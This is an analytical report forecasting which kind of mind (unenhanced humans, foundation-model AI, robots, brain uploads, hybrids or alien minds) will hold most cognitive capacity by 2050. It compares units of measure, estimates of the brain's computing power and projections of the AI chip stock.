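# Predicting what kind of mind will hold most cognitive capacity by 2050: the candidate forms and how to assess them

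## What is being predicted, and the candidate forms of future minds

This report is about which kind of mind will hold most of the solar system's cognitive capacity by about 2050. Cognitive capacity is the amount of thinking that a population of minds can do at a given time, measured in a stated unit. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, roboticists, novelists and philosophers have tried to foresee what kinds of mind might one day share the world with humans or overtake them. Until recently, human brains did practically all of the world's science, planning, accounting and design. Computers now do a growing part of this work, and writers on the subject have proposed other thinking systems that could do more of it: robots that learn by handling things, computer copies of individual brains, people with implants or edited genes, and minds of some wholly unfamiliar sort.

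Six categories cover the possibilities:

- Unenhanced humans are people without implants or engineered genomes.
- A foundation-model system is an AI built on a large neural network that has learned from broad data, together with the tools and agents around it. Today's chatbots and coding agents belong here.
- An embodied mind is an artificial mind that learns and acts through a robot body.
- An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular scanned brain.
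- A hybrid mind is a thinking system in which living neural tissue and engineered parts or genes both do essential work.
- An alien mind is either an artificial mind of a design unlike both brains and today's models, or a mind of extraterrestrial origin. These share little except unfamiliarity, so a forecaster has to estimate them separately.

A forecast of how cognitive capacity will be divided among kinds of mind has to include unenhanced humans, who hold the largest share now and will keep it if every new technology falls short. Lists of future minds usually leave them out because the people who compiled the lists were looking for something smarter than humans.

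### A question that someone could settle

The question "Which kind of mind will dominate?" is too vague to forecast, because two observers could look at the same world in 2050 and give different answers. A more precise question is which category of mind will hold the largest share of the solar system's cognitive capacity on 31 December 2050, and whether that share will be more than half.

The category with the largest share of cognitive capacity need not hold a majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foundation-model systems hold 45% of capacity in 2050, unenhanced humans 35%, embodied minds 10% and everything else 10%. A forecaster should therefore estimate both the probability that each category has the largest share and the probability that it holds more than half.

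The total covers only the solar system, so it would include a thinking probe orbiting the Sun but not the civilisation around another star that sent it. It leaves out animals because the comparison concerns the sort of work that people and their possible successors do. This excludes whales, although the statistician I. J. Good once joked that some might be ultraintelligent, since a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one.

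Forecasters disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly because they define it differently, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. AGI broadly means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. In one expert survey cited in the review, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour. The review also found that people with similar training and the same data still disagree when they share a definition, so a more precise question removes only some of the disagreement.

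### Where the list came from

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) already contained most of the list. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He expected the first to be a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars a neuron. In the meantime, he thought, people working in very close partnership with computers might perform the best intellectual feats. He declined to guess what the machines after the first would be like,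 since other machines would design them. He wrongly thought it more likely than not that all this would begin within the twentieth century.

The roboticist Hans Moravec added embodied machines and uploaded human minds to the candidates in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an adaptation of the book, Moravec (1989) argued that the fastest progress on the hardest problems would come from machines that must see and move in the real world, gaining abilities a few at a time as animals had. He had little hope for genetic engineering, because an engineered human would still be made of protein, with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second, and would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". He thought people who wanted to keep up would have to move their minds into computers. He also imagined a merger between civilisations, including extraterrestrial ones, that had each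 turned their surroundings into mind.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, very intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He did not list uploading as a separate route. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

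The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closest to a forecast of shares. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the date of the singularity at 2045 and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He gave no unit for "powerful", so nobody could check the prediction. It is also unclear which category he meant. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, he expected people to merge with their machines, which would produce hybrids, or perhaps to give up their bodies and carry on in a nonbiological form, which sounds more like uploading. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that he repeated the date in a later book.

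The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the list its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, lists his five paths as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. He did not consider them equally promising. *SRG 4*, the next summary, gives his reasons for doubting that interfaces would lead to superintelligence: surgery carries health risks, the existing channels in and out of the brain are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks.

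All of these writers were mainly asking how something cleverer than people might first arise, which is a different question from what kind of mind will hold most cognitive capacity. In Live Science's 2014 article *5 Ways the Superintelligence Revolution Might Happen*, for example, Bostrom recommended enhancing people first, and added that machines would then overtake them sooner, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. On that view, enhanced humans could greatly affect the transition and still hold a small share of capacity afterwards.

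### Three meanings of "substrate", and a rule for overlaps

People often call these forms different "substrates", meaning what a mind runs on. The term mixes three separate things: the physical material, the origin of the design, and the tie to a body. Putting each in its own column shows the overlaps.

| Form | Material | Origin of the design | Tie to a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced human | Living tissue | Evolution and upbringing | Born with one |
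| Foundation-model system | Computer chips | Training on broad data | None needed; can drive a robot |
| Embodied mind | Computer chips | Learning through a robot's own activity | Essential |
| Upload | Computer chips | Copy of a particular brain | Simulated or robotic |
| Hybrid mind | Living tissue, often with chips | Evolution plus engineering | Usually a human body |
| Alien mind, artificial | Chips or other hardware | A design unlike brains or today's models | Any |
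| Alien mind, extraterrestrial | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An upload could run on the same chips as a language model, in the same building. A foundation model in a data centre may control a robot on a factory floor hundreds of miles away. Moravec predicted something like this, expecting that by about 2030 robot builders would be able to buy "superb intellectual capabilities" wholesale from the conventional AI industry.

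Overlaps of this kind can change the answer. In the invented example above, embodied minds held 10% of capacity and foundation-model systems 45%. If foundation models in data centres turn out to do all the robots' thinking, that 10% moves across, and foundation-model systems go from 45% to a majority of 55% without a single chip having changed. So a forecaster needs a rule that places each unit of capacity once. The following tests do this if one applies them in order and stops at the first that fits:

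1. The mind, or the line of machines that produced it, began somewhere other than Earth: alien mind, extraterrestrial.
2. Living neural tissue has a direct physical link to engineered parts, or carries engineered genes, and the system would lose much of its ability without the tissue or without the engineering: hybrid mind.
3. A living human brain does the thinking, and test 2 does not apply: unenhanced human.
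4. The design is a copy of a particular scanned brain, whatever chips or body it uses: upload.
5. The system gained most of its abilities through a robot body and acts through one: embodied mind.
6. A large neural network trained on broad data does most of the thinking: foundation-model system.
7. Any other artificial mind: alien mind, artificial.

The rule classifies machine minds mainly by the origin of their design. Classifying them by material would group uploads with language models, even though uploads depend on someone scanning and modeling a brain, and language models depend on training continuing to yield improvements.

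By this rule, the robot controlled from a data centre is a foundation-model system, unless it learned most of what it can do through its body, in which case it is an embodied mind. The patient in Moravec's story, who wakes as a computer program in "a shiny new body", is an upload. A person at a keyboard is not a hybrid, however good the software. Vinge remarked that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, but the person and the machine are connected only through eyes and fingers, so they are counted separately, the brain as human and the machine under its own form. Vinge's networks and Bostrom's organisations are not separate forms either, because a company's capacity is that of the people and machines in it. A hearing implant restores a sense but does little of the thinking, so its wearer counts as an unenhanced human.

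Kurzweil's merger is harder to classify. A brain could be directly linked to machines a million times its size. The whole is a hybrid if the work would collapse without the brain. But if the machines could do nearly all of the work with the brain disconnected, the brain is not essential and the machines' capacity counts as their own. Much of the disagreement over whether people will "merge with AI" arises because people have different cases in mind.

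The border between uploads and brain-inspired AI is blurred. Bostrom thought that, before anyone managed a faithful upload, a cruder process would yield "a distorted human-ish mind", and that even earlier the research would lead to AI with a few features borrowed from the brain. The distorted mind passes test 4 as long as it still reproduces the working of one person's brain, while the brain-inspired AI fails that test and is classified by test 6 or 7. The border between tests 6 and 7 is also blurred. By 2050 AI systems may have designed several generations of their successors, and Good's refusal to guess at their principles still seems sensible. Under the rule, such successors still count as foundation-model systems as long as a large network trained on broad data does most of the thinking, however much else has changed.

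### Does the material matter?

Three of the forms put a mind on chips, and the artificial kind of alien mind probably would too. Philosophers have long debated whether that is possible in principle. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it relates to other states. Pain, for example, is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that in turn produces wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. This view implies substrate independence: a mind depends on its organisation, and its material matters only insofar as it can support that organisation.

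Moravec's account of uploading is also an argument for it. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models that layer. The patient can press a button that lets the program's output override the tissue's, and notices no difference. The surgeon then makes the switch permanent, removes the dead layer, and moves down a fraction of a millimetre. The process continues until the skull is empty, without interrupting the patient's train of thought. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec allowed readers to treat such proposals as thought experiments, though he thought they were real possibilities.

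The story makes the argument feel stronger than it is. The button compares signals, so it can reveal only a difference in function. If the patient's experience were fading while every signal stayed the same, the patient would still report that nothing had changed. Anyone who doubts functionalism can accept that the operation would work as Moravec describes and still deny that the result is a conscious person.

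The main objection is that consciousness may need biology. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin distinguish several versions. Some philosophers identify conscious states with brain states, which rules out conscious machines directly. Others, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Anil Seth, can accept that consciousness depends on functional organisation and still hold that only living things have the right kind, so functionalism alone does not guarantee that an upload would be conscious. The paper classifies John Searle as holding that conventional computers lack the necessary features, though some other artificial system might have them. Mogensen and colleagues disagree about how plausible these theories are, and conclude only that the matter is too uncertain to dismiss conscious machines. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological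 substrates, but the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" and probably drew few sceptics.

A forecast of cognitive capacity doesn't need to settle most of this. A computer model of digestion doesn't break down any food, and the objectors suspect that a model of a conscious brain may likewise feel nothing. But a model that produces a valid proof or a sound bridge design has done cognitive work, whether or not it experienced anything. The forecast needs to assume only that machines can perform such tasks. Good's and Bostrom's definitions rest on performance, and Sarma and colleagues define AGI by measurable task performance. In a forecast of this kind, "mind" means a system that does cognitive work, with or without an inner life.

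The weaker assumption could still be false. The mathematician Roger Penrose, whom Vinge names alongside Searle as a serious critic, argued that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. If he is right, there is some cognitive work that ordinary computers can't do, however large they are. Unlike Searle's claim, Penrose's depends on what machines can do, so it becomes harder to defend with each new kind of mathematics that a machine masters.

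Consciousness could still affect the capacity forecast, because people deciding whether to have their brains scanned will want to know whether the upload will be conscious. Beliefs about functionalism could therefore affect how many uploads there are, though not how much work each can do. A forecast of conscious minds might also differ considerably from a forecast of capacity. If the biological view is right and chips do most of the thinking in 2050, unenhanced humans could hold a small share of the capacity and still be nearly all of the conscious people.

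## Choosing a measure of cognitive capacity

Cognitive capacity has no standard unit, and the choice of unit can by itself determine the forecast. There are at least seven candidates: raw operations per second, communication within the system, energy, the number of minds, capacity for welfare, the share of consequential decisions, and cognitive work done.

### What a forecaster could count

Engineers usually state raw computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. An operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a format like scientific notation. Chip makers publish the figure for their products, so a forecaster can add up the computing power of all the AI chips in the world. But the measure leaves out software, so a chip has the same FLOP/s whether it runs a useless program or one that designs a bridge. It also leaves out memory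 and data movement. If a machine has too little memory or moves data too slowly, some of its arithmetic units will sit idle.

Moving data is often the main bottleneck in large computers. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large network that a machine can follow each second. In a brain, the links are synapses, the junctions between neurons. Multiplying 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1–2 signals a second gives between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The range is fairly narrow, and the calculation requires no theory of what a neuron computes. However, the comparison assumes that following a link in a computer does the same job as a neuron's signal. The benchmark's networks are also much sparser than the brain, with about 32 links per node compared with several thousand per neuron.

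Operations, communication and storage are not interchangeable measures. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* estimated the cost of matching one brain on each, at 2015 prices. The hardware would cost $300 to $3,000 for storage, $200 million to $7 billion for communication, and $100,000 to $3 × 10¹⁶ for operations. The top of the range for operations is more than the world's annual output.

Energy use is easy to measure. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use about 160 gigawatts. But by this measure, a wasteful machine has more cognitive capacity than an efficient one doing the same job.

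Software minds are harder to count than people. Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, notes that one model on one cluster of chips might talk to users as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts a hundred minds because he goes by the users' relationships, but counting models would give one.

Shiller also weights some of his counts by a "mindedness" score. He rates a system 1, 2 or 3 on each of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and flexible intelligence. He adds the ratings, squares the sum and divides by 225, the highest possible square. He squares the sum because he thinks the traits matter more in combination. A virtual friend rated 3 on four traits and 2 on the other scores 14²/225, or 0.87.

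Shiller's most numerous digital minds are characters in simulations and partners in pretend play, many of which exist only briefly or occasionally. When he multiplies the number of each kind by its mindedness and hours of use, however, virtual friends and robot pets lead in his median projection.

The score suits Shiller's purpose of identifying AI systems that look like candidates for moral consideration. It would be a poor weight for cognitive capacity, because a stable personality raises the score but doesn't help a system design a better bridge. No trait can score below 1, so even the simplest program gets 25/225, or a ninth of a full mind, and a billion trivial programs would outweigh a hundred million highly capable ones.

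Capacity for welfare, meaning how much well-being or suffering a population could have, is the right measure for some ethical questions, and researchers have surveyed experts about it. But estimating it requires judging which machines are conscious, and forecasting cognitive capacity doesn't.

The share of consequential decisions that each kind of mind makes is closer to what many people mean when they ask who will "dominate". A forecaster could list court rulings, large investments and government appointments, and record who made each. But this would measure authority rather than thinking. If a minister signs a plan that a machine drafted in full, the decision counts as the minister's even though the machine did most of the thinking. Laws could require humans to make every such decision even if machines held nearly all the cognitive capacity.

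That leaves cognitive work, measured in the hours a skilled person would need to produce the same result. (Shiller uses "cognitive work" for the number of basic computations, which is closer to raw operations.) Measuring in human hours compares brains and machines by what they can achieve, regardless of how they do it. It takes a lot of effort, because somebody has to choose tasks, time people on them and judge the results. The answer also depends on which tasks are chosen. Some results can't be measured in human hours at all, because no number of people could have produced them.

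### How much computing matches one brain

Comparing people with chips in FLOP/s requires deciding how many FLOP/s to assign to a brain. The most careful attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after he consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, given the right software. He deliberately did not ask for the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, because it's unclear what that would mean. Similarly, you can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge like a steel one, without knowing what it would mean for those bricks to be equivalent to the steel.

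Carlsmith used four methods and gave most weight to the "mechanistic" one, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts:

1. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second.
2. Modelling the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 operations. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
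3. Each neuron also "decides" whether to fire. Models of this take between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ for the whole brain.
4. Learning changes the connections. Several experts thought that it would roughly double the cost of a brain that did not learn, so Carlsmith kept the same range.
5. The brain has other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells. Most are slower, less precise or less common than ordinary firing, so he doubted that they would add much.

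The "functional" method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up the computing they need for it to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes a billion calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Scaling up from newer neural networks that predict the retina's signals gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though these networks may use far more computing than the job needs. Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex. An image classifier that handles ten pictures a second, about the human rate, uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Using inputs he called "very made-up", he guessed that matching human vision at this task would take a hundred times more, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

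The "limit" method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. If each operation erases at least one bit, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts can perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. A computer might need more than this to match the brain, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOPs, and in theory a system can compute while erasing very little. The "communication" method is based on how fast the brain moves information. One comparison with an Nvidia V100 chip suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, and converting the TEPS estimate gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked these figures and gave them little weight.

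He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he said the case for needing less than 10¹³–10¹⁷ seemed stronger to him than the case for needing more. He also warned that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

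The underlying science is weak. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. He also cites Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in it, the methods failed to give a meaningful account of how it processes information.

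Even with a correct figure for the brain's computing speed, it would be hard to say how many chips would match it. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound and notes that a gaming graphics card nearly reaches it. A reader replied that the card reaches that speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, while the brain's signals are sparse, with most connections silent at any moment.

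### Why other estimates differ so much

AI Impacts' hardware-cost page gives a range of about 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, a factor of roughly 300 billion. Its survey of published estimates, *Brain performance in FLOPS*, gives a wider range, from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain, and got 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ depending on whether the model includes only the firing of neurons, their detailed electrical behaviour, or their chemistry as well. Drexler compared brains with AI systems on particular tasks and concluded that less than 10¹⁵ would be enough for the brain's basic functions. The emulation figures matter for uploads, but Carlsmith's range is better for measuring what unenhanced humans can do, because it estimates the computing needed to match the brain's performance.

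The range of estimates for the brain's computing power is still wide enough to reverse a forecast. Suppose the world's AI chips total 10²⁴ FLOP/s, a figure invented for illustration. If one brain is equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/s, eight billion people have 8 × 10²² FLOP/s and machines hold 93% of the combined total. At 10¹⁵ per brain, machines hold 11%, and at 10¹⁷, about 0.1%.

### Testing raw operations on roundworms

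The forecast excludes animals, but they are still useful for testing a unit of cognitive capacity. If raw operations measure the kind of thinking the question is about, humans should score far higher than worms and insects.

Neurons do the computing in a brain, so counting them is a rough way to apply the raw-operations unit to living things. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?*, last updated in 2018, multiplies the population of each large group of animals by the neurons in a typical member. Its inputs give these totals:

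| Group | Individuals | Neurons in each | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes (roundworms) | 3.9–7.4 × 10²⁰ | 302 | 1.2–2.2 × 10²³ |
| Insects and other land arthropods | 10¹⁹ | 5,800 for most; 100,000–200,000 for 1–5% | 0.7–1.6 × 10²³ |
| Fish | Up to 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 5 million in the smallest | 0.4–1.4 × 10²³ |
| Humans (2015) | 7.3 × 10⁹ | 86 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |

The three animal groups together have roughly 400 to 800 times as many neurons as humanity, and nematodes alone have about 200 to 350 times as many. The blog gives higher upper totals for nematodes, but multiplying its stated populations by the number of neurons per nematode doesn't produce them.

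Some of the inputs are rough. The nematode population rests partly on soil samples from 12 sites. The figure of 302 neurons per nematode comes from *C. elegans* and seems reasonable, since BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* gives under 300 for such animals. Nobody had counted the neurons in a springtail, the tiny soil creature that stands in for most of the arthropods, so the blog scaled down from a fruit fly by body size. What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023) allows a partial check on the fish estimate. It puts the average fish at 5.7 grams and 19.9 million neurons. With the blog's ten billion tons of fish, those averages give 3.5 × 10²² neurons, close to the low end of the table. Humans would match the combined animal total only if that total were several hundred times too high.

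A neuron count exaggerates nematodes' share of operations, because operations depend on signals crossing synapses and nematodes have few synapses per neuron. *C. elegans* has about 7,000 connections, or 23 per neuron, while a human neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000. In total, the world's nematodes have roughly 3–5 × 10²⁴ connections and humans have 7 × 10²³ to 7 × 10²⁴. If signals are about equally frequent in both, nematodes and humans perform a similar number of operations.

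That result is still absurd for a measure of science, planning, accounting and design. The unit adds up hundreds of billions of billions of tiny nervous systems as if they could work together, which they can't. It has the same problem with machines, because a billion separate chips in household appliances might match a large data centre in FLOP/s but be unable to do any of its work.

### The same world with three winners

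A hypothetical 2050 shows how much the choice of unit affects which kind of mind holds the most cognitive capacity. All the numbers are invented except Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for an emulation that models the firing of neurons.

Suppose there are 9 billion unenhanced humans, who can each do an average of four hours of skilled cognitive work a day, counting children and the very old. There are also 50 million uploads running at human speed, and 2 billion copies of foundation-model systems, each using 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and working at the pace of a skilled person. The uploads and the copies all run around the clock.

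| Form | Number of minds | Raw operations (FLOP/s) | Skilled human-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced humans | **9 billion** | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 36 billion |
| Uploads | 50 million | **5 × 10²⁵** | 1.2 billion |
| Foundation-model systems | 2 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ | **48 billion** |

Humans have 81% of the minds, uploads have 63% of the operations, and foundation-model systems can do 56% of the work. Uploads lead in operations only because each one uses a thousand times the computing assigned to a brain to do the same work.

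The foundation-model systems' lead also depends on assuming that people can manage only four hours a day. At six hours, humans would have 54 billion hours and would lead on work as well. A forecaster who chooses this unit should therefore state, before seeing any results, how many hours a day a person can sustain.

### A main unit and a cross-check

The best main unit is the amount of skilled cognitive work a population could do in a day, measured in human-hours. The forecaster should use a fixed set of tasks, weighted by how much time people now spend on them, and count a result only if it is good enough for someone to use. Because the unit measures what a population could do with the brains and machines it has, an idle machine counts if it has software that can do the work. The unit will understate the capacity of a machine that does something no group of people could do, and the forecaster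 should say so.

Raw operations make a good cross-check, with a brain set at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the calculation repeated at 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. They are much easier to total, and for machines a short formula connects them to the main unit:

human-hours a day = 24 × usable FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s needed to work at the pace of one skilled person

"Usable" leaves out computing power that the tasks can't use, for example because the chips are waiting for data. The number at the end depends on the form of mind. In the example, it is 10¹⁶ for foundation-model systems and 10¹⁸ for uploads. If no software can do a task, the machines' capacity for that task is zero, however much computing power they have.

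A unit is a bad measure if shares can change while everyone's abilities stay the same. If engineers halve the electricity that a data centre needs for the same work, its share of energy falls. If a company replaces each AI agent with two that run at half the speed, its share of minds rises. If programmers rewrite an upload's software so that it thinks just as well with a tenth of the operations, its share of operations falls. The human-hours stay the same in all three cases.

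When the main unit and the cross-check give different winners, averaging them would hide why they differ. In the example, they differ because uploads run inefficiently, which the human-hours already allow for. They could also differ because machines hold most of the world's FLOP/s but can do little of its work for lack of good software. Because the hardware would already be in place, one advance in software could then raise the machines' share of cognitive work very quickly.

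## Counting brains and chips, and projecting the count to 2050

Comparing brains and AI chips in raw operations requires three numbers: how many brains there are, how many FLOP/s to assign to each, and how many FLOP/s the world's AI chips can perform. The comparison here uses 8.2 billion people and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, with 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ as alternatives. The figure for chips comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

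### The stock of AI chips

AI chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a chip's sales, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number sold. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

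Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total AI chip sales reached roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, puts an H100's performance at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Together, the chips sold could perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Using 8-bit numbers would double this total, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of the brain's computation.

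On these numbers, one H100 has about the same raw speed as one brain. The world's brains total 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 410 times the chips' total. The chips will match the brains when there is one H100-equivalent for every person alive.

Some of the chips sold were not yet running, because cloud companies need time to install them. CoreWeave, for example, reported a delay of about three months in May 2025, and later that year a delay of only weeks. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the typical delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. The sales figures also leave out some smaller manufacturers, along with ordinary computers and phones, and they include chips that have since been retired. Epoch AI thinks the missing manufacturers and the retired chips make little difference. It has also been locating the hardware site by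 site. According to its *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it had covered by September 2026 held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. At that rate of growth, sales would reach nearly 8 million in the third quarter of 2026, and the total stock would be about 39 million by the end of September 2026. Part of this extrapolation can be compared with shipments. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents. That is a quarter of the extrapolated sales, about the same as Google's share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. With a stock of 39 million H100-equivalents, the brains' lead over the chips falls to about 210 times.

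### When the chips would draw level

The crossover year is the year in which AI chips would match all human brains in FLOP/s. If the stock multiplies by a constant factor each year, the wait is

years = ln(brain total ÷ chip total) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and assumes a constant human population of 8.2 billion. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the same as one H100, all human brains together have 410 times the capacity of that stock. A stock that doubles every year would match them in ln(410) ÷ ln(2), or 8.7 years.

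| FLOP/s per brain | Stock grows 3x a year | 2x a year | 1.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2031 | 2034 | 2048 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2035 | 2041 | 2066 |

Eight of the nine crossover years fall before the end of 2050. The brain estimate matters much more when growth is slow. Raising the estimate of a brain's computing power a hundredfold delays the crossover by four years if the chip stock triples annually, and by almost eighteen if it grows 30% a year. Whether we count chips sold or chips running matters less. Starting from 12 million H100-equivalents instead of 20 million moves the slowest date in the middle row from 2048 to 2050. Using 9 billion people instead of 8.2 billion delays that row's slowest date by about four months and the others by less.

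The measured growth rate depends on the period. Epoch AI fitted a trend of 3.3-fold a year to quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when ChatGPT had just become popular and quarterly additions were growing roughly sixfold a year. The 2.5-fold rate covers only the time since 2024. For Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI estimates growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019. An apparent further slowdown during 2024–2026 is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

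So growth since 2024 has been between the rates in the table's first two columns. The crossover dates also depend on how long that growth can continue.

### Money, electricity and factories

Epoch AI estimates that companies will spend close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026. That is almost 1% of the world's annual output, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the giant cloud companies that lead the construction. Their capital spending has been rising about 70% a year, while chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. At those rates, the computing power added each year is about 2.2 times the amount added the year before.

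To triple it every year instead, companies would have to multiply their spending by 2.3 annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, their spending would reach $65 trillion in 2031, well over half of the world's current annual output. Doubling it every year would be easier, but spending would still reach about $31 trillion in 2034. Epoch AI concludes that growth could continue at its recent pace only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy. This is possible, and some forecasters expect it, but building it into the projection would mean assuming much of what the forecast is meant to determine.

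As a second check, comparing electricity use puts the chips much closer to the brains. At 20 watts each, 8.2 billion brains use 164 gigawatts. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the draw of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculated that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including servers, networking and cooling, if every chip ran at its maximum. The machines could therefore draw almost a fifth as much power as all human brains while performing a 410th of the operations. Each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes about 1,500 watts in a data centre, compared with 20 watts in a brain.

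At that efficiency, matching the brains would take 12,300 gigawatts, nearly ten times the generating capacity of the United States, which Dean puts at 1,280 gigawatts in 2025 and expects to reach only 1,350 by 2027. Dean's figures for 2023 to 2027 imply that computing per watt improves by about 24% a year. If that continued, the power needed would fall to about 3,800 gigawatts for a crossover in 2031, 1,900 for one in 2034 and 90 for one in 2048. Slower growth would be much easier to power because the crossover would come later, giving chips more time to improve.

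Dean's forecast deserves some trust because his chip count for 2025 was close. In April of that year he projected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. His power figure of 15 gigawatts was half of Epoch AI's, though the two may have included different overheads.

Dean also considered how quickly factories could increase production. Making an AI chip involves etching circuits onto silicon wafers, stacking layers of fast memory, and joining the circuits and memory in a process called advanced packaging. He expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65-fold a year through 2027. He did not expect wafers to be a constraint in that period, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* later confirmed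 that memory and packaging had been the bottlenecks in 2025. With each chip also improving 1.35-fold a year, Dean projected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

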